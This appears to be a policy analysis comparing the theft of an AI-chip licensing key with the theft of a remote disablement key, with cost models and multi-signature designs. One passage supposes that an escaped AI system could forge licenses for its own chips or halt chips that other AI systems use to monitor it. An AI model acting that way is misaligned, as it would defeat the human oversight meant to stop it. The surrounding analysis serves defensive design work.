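CrowdStrike sells companies security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 it released a faulty update that caused such crashes. The update was available for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* (2024) reports Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million affected Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Even so, the crashes disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

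Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't yet installed it but did not restore those that had. Many of them crashed each time they restarted, often before they could download a repair, so staff had to fix them one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that, measured against the week before, more than 97% of its Windows installations were online by 24 July. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) put the figure at about 99% on 29 July, ten days after the failure, and noted that the figure normally varied by about 1% from week to week.

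Those percentages make the recovery look faster than it may have been, because they include machines that never crashed. If a fraction $x$ of CrowdStrike's Windows machines had crashed, and 3% of all its machines were still offline five days later because of the failure, then the share of crashed machines still down was

$$\frac{0.03}{x}.$$

If a fifth had crashed, for example, 15% of the crashed machines would still have been down. By the tenth day, the missing 1% was no larger than the normal weekly variation, so recovery was probably close to complete.

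The CrowdStrike failure was an accident and involved no thief or stop command. CrowdStrike withdrew the update as soon as it could and helped its customers recover, whereas an attacker would try to make the repair harder. But the failure shows how much can go wrong when millions of machines accept instructions from one source. Chips halted by a reversible stop command could be easier to restore than the crashed computers.

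### How soon anyone noticed

The forged permissions usually took weeks to come to light, while the stopped machines were obvious almost immediately:

| Case | Time from first known misuse to discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 9 days for the first forgeries, 49 for the Google certificate | Staff, then a Gmail user |
| Storm-0558 | About a month | The State Department |
| HDCP | Unknown | The poster made the leak public |
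| Viasat | Minutes | Network staff |
| John Deere | When the looters tried to start the machines | The looters |
| CrowdStrike | Within 78 minutes | CrowdStrike and its customers |

The difference is what one would expect, but six cases are too few to show how large it normally is. They also leave out undiscovered thefts, which are more likely to involve forged permissions because a forgery can stay hidden in a way that a disabled machine can't. The true gap may therefore be larger than the one in the table.

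DigiNotar could detect forgeries by comparing what its servers had signed with what its staff had approved, and the State Department could do so by examining a log of who had opened its mail. Neither check would expose a copied licensing key that a thief used only on offline chips. The table covers the misuse of keys, not their theft. Storm-0558 may have held Microsoft's key for years before using it, and somebody could also hold a stolen disablement key without being noticed.

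### What law and replacement could repair

Legal action helped most against people who sold devices openly. Ace Deal had a business in California that a court could shut down, so the threat of a lawsuit had some force. State-backed attackers were much harder to deter. In May 2022, more than two months after the Viasat attack, the United States and European countries blamed Russia for it and imposed further sanctions that week. The sanctions did not reconnect the modems. An official at the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, said they had hurt Russia financially but were not explicitly tied to the attack.

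Replacing a key was quickest when the rightful holder controlled the machines that checked it. Microsoft canceled its stolen key eight days after the State Department's report. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, although its customers needed weeks to change them. HDCP's owners could put new cryptography into later devices but had no practical way to recall the old ones. Replacing the key would be similarly impractical for AI chips with the public key wired into their circuits.

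Someone often had to visit the machines that had stopped working, which took CrowdStrike's customers days and Enercon nearly eight weeks. Data centers would have some advantages over remote wind farms because their chips are close together and technicians are nearby. The technicians would still need a restart command or a new key from the rightful holder.

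## Whom does each theft hurt more?

Forged licenses can go unnoticed for years, whereas a halt is obvious at once and people start repairing it the same day. Comparing the two in dollars is crude, but it shows which facts matter most.

### A money model

Suppose $N_d$ diverted chips run on forged licenses. Let $p$ be the hourly rent for such a chip, $u$ the share of the time it is busy, and $t_d$ the number of hours until the unauthorized use ends. That use is worth

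$$N_d \times p \times u \times t_d.$$

If somebody with a stolen disablement key halts $N_f$ lawful chips for $t_f$ hours, the owners and their customers lose

$$N_f \times (p + c) \times t_f,$$

where $c$ is the consequential loss per chip-hour. It covers everything the victims lose beyond the rent, such as sales they cannot make and staff who have nothing to do.

The examples here assume that an H100 rents for $3 an hour. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the average rent at $2.80 an hour in March 2026. By August it was close to $3, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Customers who want chips without a long contract can pay much more. The cloud company Nebius set its H100 rate at $4.50 from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS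 Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

The estimate for diverted chips uses 466,000, Epoch AI's median estimate of how many were smuggled to China by the end of 2025. None of those chips checks for a license, so this assumes that smugglers will someday move just as many chips that do, and that one stolen key will work on all of them. Those assumptions favor the thief, so it is worth trying 10,000 chips as well. However, the $3 rent undervalues the smuggled chips, because many are B200s, which rented for more than $5.50 in August. The assumption that the chips would be busy 70% of the time is a guess. The halted fleet has 100,000 chips, roughly the number that Nvidia's tracking software already covers, according to CBS News.

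Unauthorized use of 466,000 diverted chips is worth just under $1 million an hour. Halting the fleet costs $300,000 an hour, not counting any consequential loss. The first figure is larger mainly because it covers nearly five times as many chips.

The two totals are equal when

$$t_d = t_f \times \frac{N_f}{N_d \times u} \times \left(1 + \frac{c}{p}\right).$$

If there is no consequential loss, the rent cancels out and only the number of chips and how busy they are matter. For a halt that lasts ten days, about as long as CrowdStrike's customers needed to recover, the break-even times are:

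| Consequential loss per chip-hour | Cost of the halt | Break-even with 466,000 diverted chips | Break-even with 10,000 diverted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $72 million | 3 days | 143 days |
| $3 | $144 million | 6 days | 286 days |
| $30 | $792 million | 34 days | 4.3 years |
| $300 | $7.3 billion | 310 days | 40 years |

The consequential loss makes the biggest difference and has the least evidence behind it. It would be close to zero if the victims could immediately rent other chips at the usual price. They could not have done that in early 2026. SemiAnalysis lists H100s rented without a contract as sold out from February to April, and its newsletter *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a run on GPUs at the cloud companies. Someone who lost 100,000 chips then might have found nothing to rent at any price. A consequential loss of $30, ten times the rent, seems plausible for a company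 whose whole product is an AI service. A loss of $300 might be right for the small share of chips that a hospital or a payment system depends on, but probably not for an entire fleet.

If the stop command destroyed the chips, the owners would also have to replace them. At $35,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion, nearly half the cost of the worst halt in the table.

The unauthorized use could last a long time. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that in September 2026 a seller in China quoted 3.4 million yuan for a server of H100s, when the highest rent for one was 85,000 yuan a month. At that rent a buyer would need 40 months to recover the price, so nobody would pay it for a machine that was about to stop working. The article warns that a single quote does not establish a market price. Still, buyers evidently expect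 chips to earn money for years, and the Silicon Data figures support that expectation, since rents for old A100s and H100s rose during 2026. One year of unauthorized use on 466,000 chips would be worth $8.6 billion, more than the loss from any halt in the table. On 10,000 chips it would be worth $184 million, and the loss from a ten-day halt exceeds that once the consequential loss is a little under $5.

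### The thief's gain and the victims' loss

These totals measure different things, though. The $8.6 billion is what the thief and the thief's customers gain, and nobody else loses that amount, since an honest owner's chips run just as fast when someone else runs chips on forged licenses. The cost of a halt is a loss to its victims, and the thief may gain only a rival's delay or a ransom worth a fraction of the damage.

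The gain is also somewhat smaller than the model's estimate. A buyer in Beijing offered 88,000 yuan a month for an H100 server in October 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*. With eight chips in a server, that is about 15 yuan per chip-hour, or a little over $2 at seven yuan to the dollar. Operators must also pay for electricity and the chips.

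If we counted only the money victims could claim, a stolen disablement key would do more harm than a stolen licensing key in nearly every case. But the harm from a stolen licensing key lies mainly in what people do with the chips, which rental prices don't measure. The US government came close to putting a price on that harm in January 2026. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the Trump administration said it would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, with 25% going to the United States. On a chip that sells for $35,000, that would be $8,750, or about four months' rent. This figure is a poor measure of the harm, because the administration had other reasons for allowing the sales and many lawmakers thought no payment would make up for them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 that month for a bill to tighten control over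 such exports.

### The parties

Assuming that the thief copies the key and the rightful holder keeps it, most parties have more to fear from the disablement key:

| Party | Worse theft | What could reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful owners and their customers | Disablement key | The government cancels genuine licenses in response to forgeries |
| Licensing government | Licensing key | The halt comes during a war or damages an alliance |
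| Chipmaker | Disablement key | The government responds to forged licenses by banning exports |
| Importing states | Disablement key | They have few chips yet and need licensing to get more |
| States under export controls | Disablement key | Very little, since they gain from forged licenses |
| The public | Disablement key in most years | Somebody uses forged licenses to cause a disaster |

**Lawful owners and their customers.** If someone uses a stolen disablement key to halt a rented data center, the owner loses the rent and the customers bear most of the consequential loss. Lenders could suffer too. Nebius borrowed about $775 million in July 2026 against its installed GPUs and the payments its customers had promised, and a long halt would threaten both. A stolen licensing key does owners and customers little direct harm. They might face more inspections, and competitors with diverted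 chips might undercut them, but their own chips would keep running. Their main risk is that the government cancels genuine licenses along with the forged ones, as DigiNotar had to do with its certificates.

A government that requires licenses wants to stop particular people from running advanced chips. A copied licensing key defeats that purpose, and the government may keep relying on a control that no longer works. A copied disablement key leaves the government's policy mostly intact, because the government can still send stop commands itself.

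But if a foreign government's data centers were halted, it would have to decide whether to believe Washington's claim that the key had been stolen, because a valid command shows only which key signed it. During a crisis, it might conclude that the United States had attacked it. Many of the halted chips could also be in the United States. These risks are serious, but they depend on the thief choosing to attack, whereas a stolen licensing key begins to undermine export controls with the first forged license.

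**The chipmaker.** Forged licenses need not lose Nvidia a sale, because somebody has already bought every diverted chip, but they do it political harm. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything, but senators of both parties pressed him hard. Gulf News' *Nvidia scandal* reports that the company's market value had fallen to $3.6 trillion from a peak above $5 trillion. The scandal also concerned Huang's personal conduct, so smuggling explains at most part of that fall.

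A theft of the licensing key would bring the chipmaker more scrutiny from Congress, although the company might share the blame if another body decided who gets licenses. Petrie recommends this arrangement because a chipmaker might approve too many licenses to avoid bad publicity. A theft of the disablement key would hurt the chipmaker's reputation with its customers, whose machines would stop because of something the company had built into them. A competitor whose chips had no such command would have an easy sales pitch. This damage seems worse for the chipmaker than another hearing in Congress, unless Congress responded to forged licenses by closing large markets.

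**Importing states.** Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required export licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These countries could gain a great deal if Washington relaxed the rule because of on-chip licenses. A theft of the licensing key could prevent that, but the loss would mostly affect chips they had not bought yet. A thief with the disablement key could stop the data centers they already have, and they would depend on an American company or agency to restart them. A country that has just begun to build data centers might reasonably consider the theft of the licensing key worse.

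Forged licenses for chips in China would hardly hurt the Chinese government. Gulf News reports that new American restrictions have largely cut Chinese AI companies off from the newer and more powerful chips, and forged licenses would restore some of that supply. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, might lose some sales, but its customers would have more choice.

A stolen disablement key could halt the many chips that Chinese companies had bought legally. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of its less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026, Eastland reported. Chinese state media already treat the possibility as a question of sovereignty. CGTN (2025), a state broadcaster, warned that hackers could misuse kill switches and asked whether buyers of American chips truly own them. It also said the Chip Security Act provided for a remote kill switch, which was wrong or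 at least out of date. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring one. But the concern about ownership would be fair for any chip that did obey a disablement key, and a thief in a third country would be just as dangerous to China as the American government.

**The public.** Most people would notice a halt through the services they use, but would notice a licensing theft only if somebody did something terrible with the chips. The first loss is likely and moderate, and the second is unlikely and severe. If a theft of the licensing key raised the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand, the expected cost would be $1 billion a year, a little more than that of a ten-day halt with a consequential loss of $30. There are no data to settle how large the added risk is, but someone who thinks it is one in a hundred should worry much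 more about the licensing key, and someone who thinks it is one in a million can almost ignore it.

### Misuse, loss of control and concentrated power

A stolen licensing key contributes more to most kinds of misuse than a stolen disablement key, because it supplies computing power to people whom a government has refused. O'Gara and colleagues worry that AI could help criminals launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that states might use it in ways that make wars more likely. The harm depends heavily on how many chips the thief can unlock. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, the treaty proposal that requires several states to sign firmware updates, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that malicious people could probably always find small amounts of computing power outside any system of controls, but argue that the system could still govern the most powerful AI models.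 Forged licenses for 1,000 chips would therefore add little to what a criminal could get anyway, while licenses for 100,000 could give a government a serious military or espionage program.

Using a stolen disablement key is itself a cyberattack. O'Gara and colleagues note that attacks on AI could do significant harm if AI is part of critical infrastructure or runs essential services. Security teams that use AI to detect intruders could lose it during an intrusion. Because the thief would need no data center or trained model, more people could misuse a stolen disablement key than could train a dangerous system.

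Losing the licensing key is also more dangerous than losing the disablement key if an AI system escapes human control. Letting licenses expire is one way to stop such a system, but it fails if someone keeps supplying forged ones. The supplier might be a developer who refuses to obey a general halt, or even the AI system itself, if it could obtain the key and sign licenses for the chips it runs on.

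A stolen copy of a disablement key would weaken the emergency stop indirectly. The rightful holder could still send the command, and in principle a second person who could send it might even help. But careful owners would disconnect their chips or filter out stop commands to protect themselves from the thief, and those chips would no longer respond to a genuine emergency command. An AI system with the key could also halt the chips that other AI systems were using to monitor it.

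The two thefts are harder to compare on concentration of power, which O'Gara and colleagues list among AI's risks. If one government controls who may run advanced chips, a copied licensing key weakens its monopoly. That could be welcome if the government is abusing its position, though a thief would become the new center of power. A copied disablement key is worse on this count because it lets one group weaken all its competitors at once while its own chips keep running.

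The ranking changes if the thief seizes the licensing key, because one group can then decide whose chips run. Aarne and Petrie raise a similar possibility that involves no theft. They consider a treaty under which two rival blocs each make the security parts for the other's chips, but they reject this arrangement for the processor that enforces the rules, because one bloc could build deliberate flaws into the license mechanism and use them to restrict the other's chips. A state that copied both keys from a rival would be almost as powerful as a group that seized the licensing key, since it could run chips it was not supposed to have and stop the ones its rival depended on.

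### Does a stolen licensing key only bring back today's situation?

People who favor licensing can argue that a stolen licensing key is less worrying than a stolen disablement key. AI chips today run for anyone who has them, so stealing the licensing key would only undo the benefit of licensing for some chips. But nobody today can send a command that halts every AI chip in a fleet, so a disablement key would create a new danger.

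The second half of this baseline argument is mostly right. *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, makes the same general point against government-mandated security mechanisms on chips. Part of this danger already exists, because a thief with Nvidia's firmware-signing key could stop any chip that installed the thief's firmware. A disablement key would remove the installation step, making a sudden halt of a whole fleet realistic.

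The first half of the argument holds only if the key is copied. If a licensing key is lost or seized, chips that would run today without a license could stop working. The argument also assumes that governments would have allowed the same exports without licensing, which they might not have. Petrie suggests that chipmakers might accept licensing because it could let them sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. If a government allowed those sales because it trusted the licenses, a stolen key would leave more chips in the wrong hands than if licensing had never existed.

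This reliance argument can be put in numbers. Let $D$ be the computing power that smugglers would divert without licensing, and $q$ the share of it that they would still divert with licensing. Let $E$ be the extra computing power that the government exports because it trusts the licenses, and $s$ the share of those exports that the buyers could keep running on forged licenses after the government tried to stop them. The theft leaves the government worse off than it would have been without licensing if

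$$qD + sE > D, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{(1-q)D}{E}.$$

Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents can serve as $D$. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a possible value for $E$, citing a CNAS estimate that a cap in an American export rule would allow China to buy about 900,000 H200-equivalents. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does about the same number of operations a second, so the two figures are roughly comparable. If licensing halved smuggling, the theft would leave the government worse off once buyers could keep more than 37% of the extra exports running. If licensing ended smuggling, the threshold would be 73%. A foreign government with a copy of the key could probably keep nearly all of them running, while a criminal selling licenses one at a time might reach far fewer.

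Those sales did not depend on licensing, though, which is a reason to doubt the reliance argument. The Trump administration was willing to allow them without any license check on the chip, and by late 2026 Nvidia had stopped making them, according to Eastland. Export policy can loosen and tighten within a year for reasons unrelated to security technology. O'Gara and colleagues also think governments might need extremely high confidence in on-chip controls before relaxing existing restrictions, and would probably keep other safeguards too.

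They find it more plausible that such controls would stop restrictions from spreading to third countries. The November 2026 rule has now extended restrictions to Malaysia and several other countries, so Washington could offer a smaller version of the bargain by exempting a Malaysian data center if its chips required licenses. If somebody then copied the licensing key, smugglers could divert those chips to China, where they would still work.

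The baseline argument is therefore most convincing soon after licensing begins, before the government has changed which exports it allows. Each later shipment that it approves only because it trusts the licenses weakens the argument, and the government can't recall those chips when it discovers the theft. Licensing might still have been worthwhile. If it kept diverted chips from running for five years before anybody copied the key, the oldest chips would be less useful by then.

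A government might also rely too heavily on a disablement key, exporting more chips because it believes it could always stop them. Theft of the key adds little to this problem. The government can still send stop commands after the theft, and buyers could have blocked those commands by disconnecting their chips even if nobody had stolen the key.

### Who wants a new key?

The victims of a stolen disablement key would urgently want it replaced. With a consequential loss of $3 per chip-hour, a halted fleet of 100,000 chips costs its owners $14.4 million a day, so they would have staff work through the night to install a new key. Owners whose chips were still running would want one almost as much, because they could be next. Many owners would presumably prefer to have no disablement key at all, and some foreign owners might not trust the issuers of the new one. But nearly all would accept it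 if that were the only way to get their chips back.

After a theft of the licensing key, the people whose cooperation matters most, the holders of diverted chips, have no reason to accept a new key. They would lose the use of forged licenses and get nothing in return. Honest owners are not much more willing, since their chips already work and any change to a running data center carries some risk. As Petrie suggests, the government could persuade them by making a firmware update a condition of keeping a warranty, or of keeping the favorable treatment that some buyers get when they apply for export licenses. Those incentives work on companies that expect to buy more chips openly, but not on someone who bought diverted chips without a warranty and could not get an export license anyway.

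Such a holder has no reason under local law to cooperate either. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that vendors in China are not barred from selling these chips. Public records show Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips, most recently in November 2026.

A new licensing key could therefore spread quickly and achieve very little. In a fleet of one million lawful chips and 100,000 diverted ones, 91% of the chips could have the new key while every diverted chip still accepted forged licenses. An official who looked only at the percentage would think the problem was nearly solved.

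These incentives also affect the money model because they help determine how long each harm lasts. Victims work to shorten a halt, while holders of diverted chips try to keep using them until they wear out. If 10,000 diverted chips ran for five years and rents stayed at $3, the unauthorized use would be worth about $920 million, more than the $792 million cost of halting ten times as many chips for ten days with a consequential loss of $30.

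A thief's stop command would occasionally also reach a diverted chip. Whoever had that chip would want it restarted as badly as any lawful owner would, but could get the key's rightful holder to restart it only by admitting to having the chip.

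## Can a design protect against both thefts?

A design can protect against both thefts better than a single key does, mainly by requiring several keyholders to sign. But if the number of keyholders is fixed, each additional signature required for a license makes the license harder to forge and easier to block. Other safeguards involve similar tradeoffs, and some protect against one theft but weaken protection against the other.

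### How many holders must sign

Suppose $n$ regulators each have their own licensing key, and a chip accepts a license only if at least $k$ of them have signed it. The number $k$ is the quorum. A forger needs $k$ stolen keys. Blocking a license takes enough absent holders, meaning ones who refuse to sign or have lost their keys, to leave fewer than $k$ available. If $b$ holders are absent, the license fails when

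$$n - b < k, \quad \text{or} \quad b \geq n - k + 1.$$

Forging therefore takes $k$ holders' keys and blocking takes $n-k+1$ absent holders. The two numbers always add up to $n+1$, so with five holders they add up to six:

| Signatures required, out of five | Stolen keys needed to forge | Absent holders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The middle row has a lower risk of both forgery and blocking than a single key. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of copying any given holder's key in a year, and that one theft doesn't make another more likely. The yearly risk of forgery is then 5% with a single key and about 0.12%, or 1 in 860, with three signatures out of five. It is 23% if any one of the five can sign alone, and about 1 in 3 million if all five must sign. If each holder also has a 5% chance of being absent, the risk of blocking is 5% with a single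 key, 23% if all five must sign, about 0.12% if three must, and about 1 in 3 million if any one can sign alone.

Real thefts would not be so independent. If all five holders kept their keys in the same model of security module, a flaw in it might let one attack yield every key. Petrie's off-switch design needs 20 million licenses a day for 10,000 chips, so holders would have to sign automatically. If they all relied on a shared list of approved chips, an intruder who altered the list could get all the signatures without stealing a key.

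The chip itself should count the signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives sample code for firmware updates, and the same code would also work for licenses. The chip stores the holders' public keys, checks each signature against them and stops counting when it reaches $k$. It ignores a second signature from the same holder, since otherwise a thief could meet a quorum of three by using one stolen key three times. If a signing service instead kept a single key and required three employees to approve its use, a thief who copied that key could sign without their approval.

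To limit the harm from a leaked key, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of them. With six regulators, it would take four keys to forge an approval and three missing signatures to block one. With 30, it would take 20 and 11. A two-thirds rule protects better against forgery than against blocking, especially in a large group. Petrie adds that the choice isn't purely technical, because it depends on which organizations are responsible for regulating chips. *Resourced Authority* also mentions leaving the key with one regulator or an escrow agent, but then a single theft would allow forgery and a single refusal would block approval.

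### The same arithmetic for stop commands

If $k$ of $n$ holders must sign a stop command, the numbers are the same but the consequences are different:

| Message | If somebody forges it | If somebody blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| License | Unauthorized chips run | Lawful chips stop when their allowances run out |
| Stop command | Lawful chips stop | Nobody can halt chips in an emergency |

An owner who cares only about staying in business would want licenses to need few signatures and stop commands to need many. A government worried about smuggling and runaway AI systems would want the opposite.

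A thief who copied all five licensing keys could run any number of diverted chips, but the five holders could still sign licenses for everyone else. To block licenses, the thief would have to destroy keys or prevent the holders from using them, which people would notice. A thief who copied the disablement keys could halt lawful chips without doing either. The quorum for stop commands therefore has to withstand someone secretly copying keys over a long period, while the quorum for licenses also has to withstand accidents and political disputes that could keep holders from signing.

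Discovering a theft can leave an owner unable to sign, however, if the holder stops using the copied key. If three of five signatures are required, two holders could withdraw their keys and the other three could carry on, although any one of those three could then block all new licenses. If all five are required, a single withdrawal would stop new licenses. The chips would also have to stop trusting the old keys. They could not do so if the public keys were wired into their circuits, and a thief with two copied keys would then need only one more to reach a threshold of three.

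A design with stop commands also needs a quorum for restarts. If any one of the five keyholders could sign a restart, lawful owners would recover quickly from a forged stop, but a thief with one stolen key could restart chips that a government had halted in an emergency. Requiring two signatures would prevent this, and lawful owners could still restart their chips unless at least four keyholders were unavailable.

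### A license from any one of several states

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a license from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. With five states (the first row of the quorum table), all five would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. No state could therefore use licenses to punish a rival, and four could lose their keys without harming lawful owners.

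The drawback is that one stolen key could authorize every chip in the fleet. A thief could target the worst-guarded of the five keys, so better security in the other four countries would not help. Theft might not be necessary, since any member could license chips that the others wanted stopped. If China were one of the five, it could license every diverted chip in China.

This arrangement makes sense for a treaty whose members fear each other's power to switch off their chips, which is the problem Aarne and Petrie want it to solve. It would be a poor choice for enforcing export controls. They also describe requiring a license from the government of the country where the chip is supposed to operate. That would limit a stolen key to one country's chips, but it would also let that government shut down its own users' chips.

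### Who can veto a repair

The opposite extreme, where every key holder must sign, protects against forgery but gives each holder a veto. Aarne and Petrie worry about such a veto in an agreement whose members must all approve changes to the chips' firmware. A state might secretly find a flaw that frees many chips from the rules, then refuse to sign any change. The other states could neither repair the flaw nor loosen the rules on their own chips to keep up. Aarne and Petrie think even this possibility could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states.

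The proposed remedy for expiring firmware, letting fewer states extend the life of the current version, would keep everyone's chips running but leave the flaw in place. If one state's signature were enough for an extension, a thief with that state's key could also keep an old, flawed version running on diverted chips. Requiring two signatures out of three would prevent this, but any two states could then refuse to sign until the third met their demands.

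Petrie and Aarne suggest that whole-system updates could require signatures from a large majority of keyholders, while adjusting a setting within a fixed range could require a smaller majority. A chip can check that a setting is within range, but it cannot determine whether new code repairs a flaw or adds a hidden off switch. If repairs required fewer signatures, then in practice almost any change could be made with that smaller number.

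The remaining option is to give up unanimity. If four of five states could approve an update, they could repair a flaw over the fifth's objection. But they could also write rules that slowed the kind of chip or AI model the fifth state mainly used, so a powerful state would probably demand enough votes to block changes alone. If a change needs $k$ of $n$ votes, blocking it takes $n-k+1$ votes, not the $n-k$ that Aarne and Petrie give. For example, when a change needs seven votes out of ten and three voters refuse, the other seven can still pass it.

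Changing who holds the keys poses a similar problem. In *flexHEG*, a talk about security hardware for AI chips, Davidad proposes letting a quorum of key holders change its own membership, so that a scheme run by one country could later include others. The quorum could also remove a holder whose key was stolen. But a thief who copied enough keys could remove everyone else and take sole control. Changing the holders should therefore require at least as many signatures as any other action.

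### Separate keys for batches

A chipmaker could also divide the fleet into batches, each with its own key, as Petrie suggests for licensing. This limits the damage from one theft of either kind, but it doesn't reduce the average share of the fleet at risk. With 20 equal batches and a 5% yearly chance of losing each key, the chance that a thief gets at least one in a year is 64%. The expected share exposed is still 5%, the same as with one key for the whole fleet.

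Batches are still useful because the harm can grow faster than the number of chips. Owners might find replacements for 5,000 halted chips but not for 100,000. Forged licenses for 5,000 chips would also be much less useful than forged licenses for 100,000 to a government that wanted to train a large model.

How the chipmaker assigns the batches also matters, and the two thefts require opposite assignments. The chipmaker should mix the batches in every shipment to protect against a stolen licensing key, so that a thief with one key could run only one in 20 of the chips that a smuggler diverted. If each customer had its own batch, the smuggler could buy from the customer whose key the thief had. But each data center should have its own batch to protect against a stolen disablement key. Chips in a large training run wait for each other, so if the batches were mixed, a thief who could stop one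 chip in 20 everywhere might halt every run in the fleet.

A chip with both keys could use both arrangements, though mixing them would complicate manufacturing. In Petrie's off-switch, the factory builds the public key into the pattern of the circuit, so 20 keys would require 20 versions of that part of the chip. The factory could instead write the keys in after manufacture, but Petrie prefers to avoid this because somebody might write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

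### One-day and thirty-day licenses

Shorter licenses give a government more control and lawful owners less protection. The comparison here assumes that chips renew only when their allowances run out, and that renewal dates are evenly spread:

| | One-day license | Thirty-day license |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet stopped by a 12-hour outage of the signing service | 50% | Under 2% |
| Fleet stopped by a three-day outage | 100% | 10% |
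| Average time for a chip to stop after renewals end | 12 hours | 15 days |
| Licenses per chip over five years | About 1,830 | About 61 |

A thief with a copied licensing key can sign a license every day as easily as every month, so short licenses do little against that theft. They help more against an intruder who uses the signing service without copying the key. If each license needs a fresh nonce, the intruder's last daily licenses expire within a day after staff end the intrusion, while monthly licenses could last up to a month.

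Short licenses also reduce the need for a disablement key. If licenses last thirty days, a government that wants to halt chips quickly will ask for a stop command, which adds a second key that could be stolen. With one-day licenses, it could halt the whole fleet within a day by withholding renewals, but so could someone who seized the licensing key.

Owners could protect themselves against outages by renewing early. If every chip renewed its thirty-day license at the halfway point, none would stop during the first fifteen days of an outage. But an emergency halt would also take at least fifteen days to stop any chip.

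Petrie and Aarne mention the burden of frequent renewals and suggest delivering licenses through a data diode, a link that physically lets data travel only one way. An isolated data center could then receive licenses without risking a leak of its secrets. Davidad proposes a similar link for sending chips new rules as often as every ten minutes. A one-way link wouldn't work with nonces, because the chip has to send each nonce out before anyone can sign the license. It would need something like the numbered licenses in Petrie's firmware design, which an intruder could sign far in advance.

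One of Petrie's safeguards against a stolen licensing key also depends on licenses that last longer. In some of the off-switch's circuits, a license must reveal 50 of 10,000 secret bits instead of carrying a signature. Petrie assumes that monthly renewals and some restarts would use about 100 licenses in five years, revealing at most half of the bits. Daily licenses would need about 91,500 bits, nine times as many as the circuit holds.

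A license that lasts about a week seems a reasonable compromise for catching smugglers. It gives staff several days to repair the signing service, and a diverted chip that runs for another week does little harm. A week would be too slow for an emergency halt.

### A guaranteed minimum of computation

Another safeguard is to let every chip do some work even without a license or after a stop command. This reduces the harm from a forged stop command, a lost licensing key or a government that abuses its power, but it also lets holders of diverted chips use them at reduced speed. If the minimum were 10% of normal speed, 100,000 halted chips could still do the work of 10,000. But 466,000 diverted chips, Epoch AI's median estimate for China, could do the work of 46,600 without any forged licenses.

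Aarne and Petrie propose minimum chip capabilities that might favor lawful users. A chip could run anything if it could confirm that it belonged to a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. The permitted cluster size would roughly match what criminals could obtain anyway. This would keep a hospital or a small company working but would do little for a developer in the middle of a large training run.

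Chips could also always run approved programs, such as an AI model that the authorities had judged safe. That would help companies serving ordinary customers, but somebody would need a key to approve the programs. If approvals were permanent, as the paper suggests, a thief who stole that key could approve a dangerous program that nobody could later block.

The guaranteed minimum is hard to set because, as Petrie and Aarne warn, a high one weakens the controls and a low one is almost the same as having no minimum. They add that nobody can fix a security flaw in the minimum without the users' cooperation, which the holders of diverted chips would not give. A guaranteed minimum therefore protects better against a stolen disablement key than against a stolen licensing key.

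### Lessons from electricity meters

Britain faced a similar choice when it planned to replace its 47 million gas and electricity meters with ones that companies could switch off remotely. According to the Light Blue Touchpaper blog post *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), energy companies wanted the switch to move non-paying customers to prepayment without going to court. It would save the companies money but expose the whole country to the risk of an attack.

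Anderson and Fuloria, in *Who controls the off switch?*, imagine an attacker who takes over the control center for household meters, switches off tens of millions of homes, and changes the meters' keys so that nobody can switch them back on. The attacker might be a hostile state, or a criminal who switches off a few meters and demands a ransom to spare the rest. The paper also describes a real theft that resembles the theft of a chip licensing key. Prepayment meters stop by default when their credit runs out, and criminals had stolen a machine that issued credit and sold its tokens at a discount.

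Because meters face both threats, the paper rejects the simplest remedy, an emergency "on" switch in every home, since people who hadn't paid would use it too. Similarly, a local override on AI chips would fail because holders of diverted chips would be the first to use it.

**Shared control.** The paper considers letting any of Britain's six energy companies take over a meter if the company that runs it loses control of its key. But then a thief with any one of the six keys could take over everyone's meters, just as one stolen key could authorize every chip if any one of several keys were enough. The paper suggests requiring two companies, or a company and the regulator, to act together. Similarly, restarting a chip could require signatures from both the chipmaker and a regulator.

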